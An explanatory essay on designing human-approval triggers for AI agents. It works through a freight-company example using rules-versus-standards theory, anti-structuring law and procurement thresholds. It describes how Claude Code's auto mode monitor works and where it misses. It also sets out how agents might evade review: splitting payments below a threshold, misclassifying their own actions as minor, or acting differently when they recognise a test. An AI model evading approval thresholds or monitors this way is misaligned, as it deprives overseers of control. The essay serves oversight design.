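How a design handles actions that no rule covers greatly affects the approvers' workload. If the freight company's allow and deny lists covered 98% of its actions, Huang and Zhou's design would send the other 1,000 a day to its approvers. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, the approvers would get 15 a day. That reduction depends on the automatic reviewer being right about the 713 actions it let through, and the snapshot doesn't give its error rate. Freight is also harder to keep in a sandbox than code.

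Who assigns the tier also matters. In the cybersecurity design, the main agent assigns it and records its reasons, so a mistaken or misaligned agent could put its own action in the free tier. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), software sorts actions into seven classes using the tool's specification, not the agent's description of the action. Actions in the first three classes go ahead at no charge, and the rest are charged for their risk.

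A sensible rule for the freight company would use a list for the most serious actions and expected loss for the ordinary ones. Software would first block what the owners forbid, such as bribes. It would then hold anything on the list for a person to approve, including large commitments, new bank details, wider permissions and reports that could get someone fired. For everything else, expected loss would determine which actions get an automatic check and how large a sample people read. A score could still help order the requests waiting for approval, since an inaccurate score would only delay a review, not cancel it.

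## Fixed rules or case-by-case standards

Once the owners know which decisions they want to approve, they have to specify when approval is required, using either a rule or a standard. "Every payment above $50,000" is a bright-line rule, because the owners set the threshold in advance and software can apply it without judgment. "Every significant payment" is a standard, because somebody has to decide case by case what counts as significant. Lawyers have argued for decades about which works better, and most of their reasons also apply to AI agents.

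### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The freight company's owners want to see payments that could hurt the business or commit it to something new. The $50,000 threshold is a stand-in for these, since large payments do this more often than small ones. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer analysed rules as generalizations of this kind in *Playing by the Rules*. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose doesn't, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that its purpose covers. Judith Wagner DeCew's review of the book cites the example of a legal drinking age of 21, which is under-inclusive because some people over 21 can't drink responsibly.

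The $50,000 rule goes wrong in both directions.

| Payment | Would the owners want to see it? | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 road tax bill, the same as last year's | No | Holds it (over-inclusive) |
| $9,000 to settle a crash claim, with a letter blaming faulty brakes | Yes | Lets it through (under-inclusive) |
| $45,000 deposit on a contract that bars the company from serving a whole industry | Yes | Lets it through (under-inclusive) |
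| $400,000 for used trailers | Yes | Holds it |

The owners could correct some of these errors with a longer rule that exempts tax bills and covers any settlement that admits fault. It would still be a rule, because they would have fixed its content in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A standard can look better merely because people compare it with a crude rule.

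Schauer didn't consider over- and under-inclusive rules defective. When a counterexample turns up, people can revise the rule or keep following it. A rule often becomes "entrenched", so that it settles a case even when its purpose supports a different result. If the software released the tax bill without approval because the payment was plainly harmless, it would be deciding each case by the rule's purpose, and the owners would have a standard instead of a rule.

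### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's economic analysis starts from two costs. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to study the possible cases beforehand. A standard usually costs more to apply, because somebody has to work out its meaning each time. A rule is therefore a better investment when the same kind of decision recurs often. With the cost of errors included, the rule is cheaper overall when:

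*n × (A − E) > W*

Here *n* is the number of decisions, *A* is the extra cost of applying the standard to one decision, *E* is the extra cost of the rule's errors per decision, and *W* is the extra cost of writing the rule.

The freight company settles 100 claims for damaged goods a day and wants to define which settlements need approval. Writing a good rule would cost $18,000 more than writing a standard such as "significant settlements", but judging each claim under the standard would take $3 of a person's time. If errors were equally costly under both, the rule would pay for itself after 6,000 claims, or 60 working days. If errors under the rule cost $1.50 more per claim, it would take 12,000 claims, or 120 days. If they cost $4 more, the rule would never pay for itself.

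The company buys depots only twice a year, however, so a rule for them would need 60 purchases, or 30 years, to recover $18,000, even if it cost $300 to judge each purchase under a standard and the rule made no extra errors.

Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard if it costs them less to find out what the rule requires. An agent that knows the threshold can ask for approval before it negotiates. Under a standard, it may agree terms with a customer and then have to withdraw them. If that happens with one claim in 100 and costs $20 each time, the standard costs another $0.20 per claim. But agents that know the threshold can also stay below it to avoid needing approval. If this evasion costs $0.70 per claim, the rule's net advantage falls to $1 per claim and it takes 18,000 claims to pay for itself.

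Lax enforcement also affects rules and standards differently. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that when a state doesn't enforce a rule, it is fairly clear to people that it can't, and they can break the law to some extent with impunity. Non-enforcement of a standard is harder to interpret, so some people may go on complying. An agent with access to past records could likewise notice that three payments of $60,000 had gone through without the approval a rule required. It would learn less if the standard were that significant payments need approval, because somebody might have considered those three insignificant. This is only a weak argument for standards, since the company would do better to enforce its rule.

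### Who decides what is significant

The amount of a payment can be read from the invoice, but someone has to judge how significant an action is. The easiest option is to let the agent proposing the action decide. However, a single mistake can then cause both a bad action and the failure to ask for approval. For example, an agent that mistakes a five-year exclusive contract for a one-month trial will classify it as minor and sign it without asking.

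The agent's average accuracy can hide this problem. It might judge significance correctly 95% of the time, with its errors concentrated among the actions it has misunderstood. If it misunderstands 100 serious actions and so calls 80 of them minor, those 80 go ahead without approval. A separate judge that misses 17% of serious actions would let through only about 17 of the 100, provided its errors are unrelated to the agent's. A misaligned agent could call all 100 minor, and making it more capable wouldn't help.

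Five people can't judge the significance of 50,000 actions a day. A second AI model can, but it may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews, especially if both are copies of the same model. If it reads the agent's summary of a contract instead of the contract itself, it will also repeat any mistake in the summary.

### How Claude Code's auto mode applies written criteria

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews many of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that fixed permission rules still apply in this mode. A "deny" rule blocks a tool in every mode, and an "ask" rule always requires a person's approval.

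Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the user's project, since the user can review them later through version control. Most other actions go to the second model, which compares them with written criteria. It first checks the action against block rules. The default set has more than twenty, covering things like irreversible deletion and disabling logs. The model then considers exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. It is instructed to judge an action by its real effect, not the wording of the command.

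The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action it shouldn't, or the results that tools return, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, it sometimes lacks information it needs. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the second model can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

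When the second model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. The freight company could use the same design but send every blocked action to an approver.

In Anthropic's early tests, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. At the freight company, the model might treat "sort out the warehouse contract" as permission to cancel the contract. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a later version caught far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did, but recommends that people review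 high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Does AI make standards as cheap as rules?

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that AI would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which they called "micro-directives". A citizen facing a legal choice would get a command as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes the more modest claim that uncertainty about how standards apply becomes less of a disadvantage as computers get better at legal search and prediction.

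The idea suits approval triggers well, because they have to be applied before the agent acts anyway. The owners could write "ask us before any commitment we might regret being unable to leave", and a second model could check whether a particular contract qualifies.

In Kaplow's inequality, if a model judges a damage claim for one cent instead of $3, and as accurately as a person, *A − E* becomes $0.01 − $1.50. The rule then never pays for itself, even for claims that arrive 100 times a day. But if the model's errors cost $0.50 more per claim than the rule's, the rule becomes cheaper after about 35,000 claims, or 17 months. Once applying a standard costs almost nothing, the choice depends mainly on the model's accuracy. Someone still has to write the criteria, as Anthropic's list of block rules shows.

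The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which law professor Eric Posner described several experiments comparing AI models with human judges. In a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes. In a war crimes case, a defendant's sympathetic qualities slightly influenced the judges but not the models. Posner thinks this formalism may be a weakness in a judge. It is partly a strength in an approval trigger, because an agent can't avoid human approval by telling a sympathetic story, but a standard loses most of its benefit if the model reads "significant" as "large".

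Models may also err in the other direction. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested models on 128 real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers had written out the court's judgment, a rigid application of the statute, and an argument on unsupported grounds. GPT-5.6 was closer to the court's judgment than to either alternative in 120 cases, and seven of its eight misses were too rigid. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B missed 58 cases, and in 39 of those it was closest to the unsupported argument. A company that uses a small model as its judge to save money might therefore get looser and less accurate judgments.

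Two good models can also interpret the same words differently. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), nine models turned ten provisions of EU law into formal rules. They split about evenly over whether the AI Act prohibits police from using AI to categorize people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators disagree about this too, so the split probably reflects ambiguity in the law rather than a failure of the models. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Harvard Law School reports that Carissa Chen put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and concluded that the same model might answer a question differently a few months later. A company should therefore treat an update to its judging model, like a new model behind an agent,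 as a change of policy.

Another difficulty is that AI predictions are usually probabilities, and there is no obviously correct way to turn a probability into a yes-or-no legal decision (Casey and Niblett, 2025, *Problems with Probability*). If a model gives each of 100 contracts a 40% chance of being significant and is right on average, a 50% cut-off lets all of them through, including about 40 that the owners wanted to see. A 30% cut-off holds all of them for approval, including about 60 that the owners didn't want to see. The owners still have to choose a number, and "40% likely to be significant" is harder to picture than $50,000.

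Some critics object to micro-directives even if they are accurate. Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue that unrestrained personalization of law by computer is incompatible with the agency that a state should allow individuals and itself. The concern for individuals hardly applies to a payment agent, but a concern similar to the one about the state applies to the agent's owners. If they write one vague sentence and let a model interpret it 50,000 times a day, they have delegated most of the policy. They could recover some control by reading a sample of the model's decisions each month and correcting the criteria.

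### When to prefer a bright line

Fixed rules make the most sense when the owners don't trust whoever judges whether a decision needs approval. Schauer saw rules as a way to allocate power. A person who must follow somebody else's rules has less freedom than one who is told to do what seems best. If the owners suspect that an AI agent has aims of its own, they should want an approval rule that leaves it nothing to interpret.

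A fixed rule also makes it easier to prove afterwards that the company got approval. If payments above $50,000 require approval, an auditor can search the records for any that lack it. Under a case-by-case standard, the auditor can prove that a model considered whether each payment needed approval, but has to judge again whether its answer was right. Posner warns that the reasons an AI gives aren't necessarily what motivated its decision, so the model's explanation may not settle this.

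The third advantage of fixed rules is that they are harder to argue around under pressure. When a customer is threatening to leave on a Friday evening, someone can always find a plausible reason why the contract isn't significant. An approver who accepts that reason once will find it harder to refuse the next request. A fixed rule prevents this argument, but only if the people under pressure can't change it that evening.

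A fixed rule can fail in cases its writers did not foresee. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who generally favoured rules over discretion, conceded in an essay excerpted on Harvard's *legal theory* page that every rule has "a few corners that do not quite fit". The SEC's staff rejected a pure percentage test of materiality for much the same reason. AI agents may find these corners faster than people do, because they take so many actions and embarrassment does not stop them from exploiting a technicality. Rules can also be less clear than they look. A rule that requires approval for payments, for example, may not settle whether an agent needs approval to swap ten trucks for a warehouse.

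Fixed rules seem best for decisions where missing even one would be very serious and software can recognize the act, such as changing a supplier's bank details or widening an agent's permissions. They are a poor way to find decisions whose seriousness is harder for software to recognize, such as a $9,000 settlement in which the company admits to faulty brakes.

### Fixed floors and rebuttable presumptions

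The owners can use both a fixed rule and a case-by-case standard. Under the rule, every payment or commitment of $50,000 or more waits for human approval. A second model judges everything else against the standard. The model can require approval for more decisions but can't waive the rule, so even a serious misjudgment by the model can't release a $3 million payment.

The $50,000 threshold misses eight of the freight company's 20 high-consequence actions a day. Suppose a model judge catches six of those eight and wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless actions. These rates would be roughly in line with Anthropic's early results for code.

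| Trigger | Requests per day | High-consequence actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | 40 | 12 |
| $5,000 or more | 900 | 17 |
| $50,000 or more, plus anything the model judges significant | 246 | 18 |

The mixed trigger catches more than the $5,000 threshold does and sends approvers about a quarter as many requests. But freight may be harder to judge than code. If the model stopped 2% of harmless actions, approvers would get over 1,000 requests a day and the advantage would disappear.

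A rebuttable presumption works in the opposite direction. Payments above $50,000 need human approval unless good evidence shows they are routine, as when the road tax bill matches last year's. This reduces needless reviews, but every exemption could let a serious payment through unreviewed. It matters who can rebut the presumption. The US budget office lets an official do so in writing for uses of AI that it presumes to be high-impact. At the freight company, it should be a person or software that checks the payment against an approved contract, never the agent proposing the payment.

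The presumption also has to be fairly hard to rebut. Schauer preferred rules that give way only to especially strong reasons. If any good reason is enough, somebody has to weigh all the reasons every time, and the company is in effect deciding case by case while believing that it has a rule.

Auto mode also limits exemptions. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without a check, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the second model would then never check the most dangerous commands. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions that the second model should never approve even when the user asks, such as sending a company's secrets to an outsider. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

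The mix of rules and standards can change as the company gains experience. When a new kind of decision appears, such as the first contract for driverless trucks, the owners know too little to write a good rule, so they can begin with a standard and have a person apply it. After a few hundred cases, the approvers' decisions show where a rule could draw the line. If those records cut the extra cost of writing a rule for claims from $18,000 to $3,000, and the rule's errors still cost $1.50 more per claim than the standard's, the rule would pay for itself in 20 working days instead of 120.

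## Splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold

If the freight company's agents need approval for payments of $50,000 or more, an agent can pay a $120,000 repair bill in three parts of $40,000 without asking anyone. Splitting gets around any threshold that applies to one transaction at a time, including limits on government contracts and company mergers. American lawmakers have tried to stop the splitting of cash transactions at banks since the 1980s, and auditors have measured some of the costs.

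### The $10,000 cash report

US banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Casinos and money services businesses, such as firms that transfer cash abroad, must do the same. The report lists the names, addresses and taxpayer numbers of the people involved. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, which keeps it in a database that investigators can search.

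The bank can accept the cash without anyone's approval, so the reporting requirement is milder than a human-approval rule, but it gives people a similar reason to stay below the threshold. A drug dealer with $19,000 can avoid the report by depositing $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday.

The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, puts the equivalent at about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. Inflation is probably one reason filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, though better software for detecting related transactions also contributed. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, there would have been at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

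The national threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was considering raising it. The Treasury might also consider how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A Senate bill, the *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation. FinCEN has instead lowered the threshold for some money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico, which must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

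### Adding up, a crime and reports of suspicious patterns

Since 1987, banks have had to add together the cash transactions they know were made by or for the same person on one business day. If a shop owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and an employee deposits another $6,000 for the shop at a different branch in the afternoon, the bank must report $12,000.

This addition covers only one day and one bank. Someone who deposits $9,900 a day for a week, or $9,900 at each of five banks in an afternoon, never reaches a total that any bank has to report. Section 5324 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, covers both cases by making it a crime to split a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of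 a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The crime depends on purpose because people split payments for many reasons. In an example a Senate committee gave in 1986, a person who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, breaks the law only if the aim is to prevent a report. A person who splits $2,000 into four parts of $500 does not break the law either, because the full amount would not need a report.

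Making structuring a crime achieves little if it goes unnoticed, and small deposits don't trigger currency transaction reports. Banks therefore also have to file suspicious activity reports, which Congress authorized in 1992. According to GAO, banks must generally file one when a transaction of $5,000 or more looks suspicious. In 2023 FinCEN counted over 500,000 reports of suspected structuring below the $10,000 threshold.

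| Cash deposits | Must the bank add them up? | Are they a crime? | Might a bank find them suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes | Only if meant to prevent a report | Yes |
| $9,900 a day for a week at one bank | No | Only if meant to prevent a report | Yes |
| $9,500 at each of five banks on the same day | No | Only if meant to prevent a report | Less likely, because each bank sees one deposit |
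| A shop's real takings of about $9,500 a day | No | No | Yes |

A reporting threshold can help to catch criminals even when they evade it. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them more likely to appear in suspicious activity reports. But an honest shop's deposits can look just like a criminal's.

### Ratzlaf and the meaning of "willfully"

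In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada, and had a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff told him they had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's check without a report. They provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of his debt.

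Ratzlaf admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four and reversed his conviction. The penalties applied to anyone "willfully violating" the law, and the majority thought "willfully" would add nothing if intending to avoid the report were enough to convict.

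The majority also denied that structuring is so obviously wrong that anyone who does it must know it is a crime. For example, a shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars. Similar behaviour is legal in other contexts. An 1862 American law put a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more, and the Court said in 1873 that a person could legally avoid it by writing two $10 checks.

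Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the dissenters, rejected the comparison with taxes. He argued that some tax avoidance is an accepted part of the tax system, but that a person who evades a cash report deprives the government of all the information the report was meant to provide. He predicted that the decision would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases".

It disrupted existing cases. Investigators had mostly not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. People who had already been convicted filed large numbers of petitions with the courts.

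In September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress removed the requirement to prove that the defendant knew splitting transactions was a crime. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant split a transaction, knew that banks report large cash transactions and intended to prevent a report. The shopkeeper who wanted to avoid an audit could therefore be guilty today, although Blackmun doubted that the law would cover someone with legitimate business reasons for making frequent deposits.

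### Twenty million reports a year

FinCEN estimates that a currency transaction report takes about eight minutes to file. At 20.9 million reports a year, that is 2.8 million hours, or full-time work for about 1,400 people. GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that a report costs $3.40 on average, which would be $71 million a year. Some banks and credit unions found the $3.40 figure reasonable, but others put the cost at $10 to $81 per report.

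Investigators open few of these reports. From 2014 to 2023, banks and other firms filed 167 million of them, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of those through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. In 2023, agencies accessed fewer than 3% of the decade's reports through the portal and their own systems combined. These figures measure use only roughly, because a report that investigators open may not help them, and they can read some of a report's information on a search page without opening it.

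A database can be valuable even if people read little of it, because nobody knows in advance which names investigators will need. About 91% of the agencies in GAO's survey considered the reports important, but 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency.

Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%. But the size of a transaction is a weak guide to whether investigators will want to see it. In 2023 agencies accessed 3.4% of the reports above $50,000 and about 2.2% of those below. The freight company could check its own threshold by recording how often approvers change or refuse payments of different sizes.

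Adding transactions together also costs money and reduces privacy. Some banks identify everyone who deposits cash, in case later deposits bring the day's total above $10,000, while others ask for identification only when a single transaction exceeds that amount. One large bank had reports that covered more than 750 people or businesses. Investigators said such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace.

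The reporting system can create the behaviour it is supposed to detect. Many banks told GAO that some customers uncomfortable giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. The bank may then have to file a suspicious activity report about someone who only wanted privacy.

### Seizures from lawful businesses

The US government can seize money involved in structuring even if the money comes from a lawful business. Agents need probable cause to seize it. To keep it in a civil case, the government must show that structuring more likely than not occurred.

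TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency (IRS), examined seizures from 2012 to 2015. In 231 cases the money had a legal source, and the owners lost $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. In 83% of the sampled investigations, the money was legal and the IRS had identified no tax violation, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2017). Only 9.4% involved illegal activity or illegal sources.

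IRS agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after seizing their money. Owners gave realistic explanations or defences in 54 investigations, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered those explanations or defences. Structuring can be illegal even when the money comes from a legal source, so some of the owners may have broken the law.

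In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department said in March 2015 that it would focus on people who structure transactions to hide significant crimes. Investigations with civil seizures based mainly on structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. They had already fallen from 241 in 2012, so the new policy may not explain the whole drop. The head of the IRS's criminal investigators defended the earlier seizures by saying that the law doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal sources, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*.

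### Can an AI agent intend to evade a threshold?

The crime of structuring depends on a person's purpose, which is harder to identify in an AI agent. Suppose the freight company scores its repair agents on how quickly they get trucks back on the road. A $120,000 payment waits three hours for an approver, but three payments of $40,000 go through in seconds. If the company trains the agents on these scores, they may learn to split payments simply because smaller ones finish sooner, without aiming to escape human review.

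Several agents can also get around a threshold without communicating. Suppose four agents run different depots, and each orders $30,000 of winter tyres from the same supplier on the same morning. The company has committed $120,000 without human approval, although each agent ordered only what its own depot needed and none of them split an order.

It is unclear whether splitting the repair bill meets the legal test for structuring. The payment log proves that the agent made three payments, and the agent probably knew the threshold if its instructions mentioned it. But the agent's explanation for the split is weak evidence of intent.

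Unlike a prosecutor, the company can run the agent again. It could give a copy of the agent the same bill in a simulated payment system with a threshold of $30,000. If the copy pays in five parts of $24,000, the threshold is probably causing the split. If it still makes three payments of $40,000, the split may have another reason, such as three separate invoices from the repairer.

This experiment wouldn't prove intent, since an agent that had only learned that small payments are faster would also respond to the lower threshold. An agent that recognized the simulation might also behave differently. But the result could help the company decide whether to change how it trains its agents.

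### Which legal remedies suit AI agents

Adding related transactions together suits AI agents well and doesn't require a test of purpose. Criminal law needs that test because imprisoning someone for an innocent habit would be unjust, but holding a payment until a person has read it doesn't punish anyone. The owners have a reason to see both the $120,000 repair bill and the $120,000 of tyres, whatever the agents intended.

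The company can also add up payments more completely than a bank can, because a bank doesn't see what its customers deposit elsewhere. The company can record every payment its agents make, provided they can't open accounts its software doesn't track. It still has to decide which payments belong together and over what period. The reports on 750 people or businesses show why it shouldn't combine so many that the approver can't tell what the request is about.

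Reports of suspicious patterns can help find splits that adding up payments misses, such as payments spread over several months or sent to two suppliers with the same owner. A person should investigate before the company takes any drastic action. Suppose 30 honest suppliers regularly send bills for $40,000 to $50,000, and agents are splitting larger bills from three others into payments of that size. Software that flags repeated payments in this range will identify all 33 suppliers. Checking their invoices at 20 minutes per supplier would take 11 hours, which is manageable once a quarter, whereas freezing payments to all 33 could put a small supplier out of business.

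Punishing the agent is much less useful. Fines and prison deter people because they have money and freedom to lose, but an AI agent has neither. The company could lower an agent's score for splitting payments, but that might teach it to split them in ways the software doesn't detect. It would be better to remove the incentive by not counting the time an agent spends waiting for approval. Penalties still make sense for people, such as a manager who tells an agent to keep every payment below $50,000 to avoid review.

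The company also shouldn't make approval depend on proof that an agent meant to evade the threshold. Its software would then have to determine the agent's intent before holding a payment, and any mistake could let a payment through without human approval. Intent matters more when the company decides what to do with the agent afterwards. If the agent's records show that it planned to hide a payment from the approvers, the company should remove the agent's access to money and check its other work. If the agent split payments only because the company rewarded speed, changing the reward may be enough.

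## Splitting contracts and mergers: rules and measured effects

Public authorities in the EU spend around €2.6 trillion a year on goods, services and building work, about 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. They must advertise contracts above certain values and hold a competition for them. Competition tends to lower prices and makes it harder for an official to favour a friend's company. But it takes time and paperwork, so smaller purchases usually go through simpler procedures, in which officials may be able to choose which firms to invite.

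An official who wants to keep that choice can divide a large purchase into small ones, much as people divide cash deposits to avoid a bank report. Companies can also keep a merger below the size that requires notifying the authorities. Contracts and mergers leave better records than cash does, so economists have measured how people respond to these thresholds and sometimes what those responses cost.

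### Thresholds and the ban on subdividing

Buyers must publish an EU-wide invitation to tender when a contract reaches these values, which come from TED, the EU's online journal of public tenders.

| Purchase | 2024–2025 | 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services for central government | €143,000 | €140,000 |
| Goods and services for other public authorities | €221,000 | €216,000 |
| Goods and services for utilities | €443,000 | €432,000 |
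| Public works | €5,538,000 | €5,404,000 |

The amounts fell because of exchange rates. Every two years, the EU adjusts its thresholds to match a World Trade Organization agreement, which states them in special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2152* (2025) made the latest adjustment. A ministry could therefore buy €141,000 of software without an EU-wide tender in December 2025 but not in January 2026, although the purchase was no more important in January.

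Article 5 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) bars public buyers from choosing a method of valuing a contract "with the intention" of escaping the directive. It also bars them from subdividing a purchase "with the effect" of escaping the directive, unless they have objective reasons. The second ban is easier to enforce because the official has to justify the split, and nobody has to prove what the official intended.

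Most of Article 5 covers what counts toward a contract's estimated value. The estimate is the total the buyer may pay, before value-added tax, including any options and renewals in the contract documents. If the buyer awards a purchase in several parts, called lots, their combined value determines whether the directive applies to each lot.

Suppose a city wants €300,000 of school furniture and divides it into lots of €120,000, €70,000, €50,000, €40,000 and €20,000. Each lot is below the city's threshold of €216,000, but the total is above it, so all five normally need the full procedure. The city can exempt lots of goods or services worth less than €80,000 each, as long as the exempted lots make up no more than 20% of the total, which here is €60,000. It could exempt the two smallest lots, which add up to exactly that amount, but not the €70,000 lot.

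Other provisions deal with purchases spread over time:

- For regular or renewable contracts, the buyer adds up contracts of the same type over 12 months.
- For a framework agreement, which sets terms for later orders, the buyer counts the most it expects to order over the whole term.
- For a service with no total price and no end date, the buyer multiplies the monthly price by 48.

These methods can give very different values. If the city hires cleaners for €5,000 a month with no end date, the contract counts as €240,000 and needs an EU-wide tender. If it signs a new one-year contract each January, the 12-month total is only €60,000. The city would break the rule if it chose yearly contracts to avoid the tender. But it might have a good reason to want them, such as an uncertain budget, and the city's motive can't be determined from the contract values alone.

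Under Article 5, an authority must normally add together the purchases of all its units, but a unit that is independently responsible for its own purchasing may count its purchases separately. The freight company's four depots, whose agents each ordered $30,000 of tyres, would probably have to combine their orders if one head office ran all the purchasing. The exception makes sense for a school that manages its own budget, but it also gives organizations a reason to create more nominally independent units.

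US federal rules focus more on purpose. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long prohibited officials from splitting a purchase "merely" to use simplified procedures or to avoid the requirements that apply above the lowest threshold, the one for "micro-purchases". In October 2025 the government raised the micro-purchase threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 and the general limit for simplified procedures from $250,000 to $350,000. A higher threshold can make splitting easier because an official needs fewer pieces. For example, bringing a $600,000 purchase under the simplified limit would have taken at least three orders before the change, but now takes only two orders of $300,000.

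### The EU's proposed reform

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the three main procurement directives with a single regulation, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. Ministers debated the proposal on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026), so the existing rules still apply.

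A draft published with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* keeps the current thresholds. Its guiding principles forbid buyers to design a purchase "with the intention of excluding it" from the regulation, but intention would be harder to prove than effect. The draft also changes the valuation rule, so that buyers would estimate the most they will spend on satisfying a *need* over the entire duration of the contract, whether they award it to one supplier or several. If the city hired three firms on three contracts to clean its schools, the work would still count as one need. This seems a better defence against splitting than a ban based on intention, though an official could still describe one need as three.

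The Commission also wants buyers to consider dividing large contracts, because small firms often can't bid for the whole contract. So dividing a purchase isn't in itself a sign of misconduct. The European rules mostly allow it but stop buyers from using the smaller contract values to avoid competition.

Buyers can also get around a threshold by enlarging a contract after signing it. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* reports that, under the proposal, changes worth up to 15% of a contract's initial value would need no new procedure. A ministry could then add €150,000 to a €1 million contract, more than it may spend on a separate purchase without an EU-wide tender. Without such an allowance, buyers would have to reopen the competition whenever a builder found an unexpected pipe that added work. An approval rule for AI agents needs a similar allowance, with a limit on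 the total of all changes since a person last approved the contract.

### How economists measure bunching

If people adjust their purchases to avoid a threshold, more contracts than expected will have values just below it. Economists call this excess bunching. They measure it by comparing the actual number of contracts at each value with an estimate of how many there would have been without the threshold.

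Suppose an auditor has a month of the freight company's payments and wants to know whether the agents are avoiding the $50,000 threshold. The auditor would:

1. Sort the payments into narrow ranges, such as $40,000–$45,000, and count the payments in each.
2. Set aside the ranges near $50,000, where the threshold may have distorted the numbers.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining ranges and extend it across the gap. The curve gives the expected counts.
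4. Subtract the expected counts from the actual ones.

With invented figures, the result might look like this.

| Payment | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000–$45,000 | 102 | 117 | +15 |
| $45,000–$50,000 | 90 | 165 | +75 |
| $50,000–$55,000 | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| $55,000–$60,000 | 71 | 36 | −35 |
| $60,000–$65,000 | 63 | 58 | −5 |

The two ranges below the threshold contain 90 more payments than the expected 192, an excess of 47%. Above the threshold, 90 payments are missing, which suggests that agents moved payments from above it to below it. The auditor can test how much of this is chance by repeating the calculation on many random samples of the payments.

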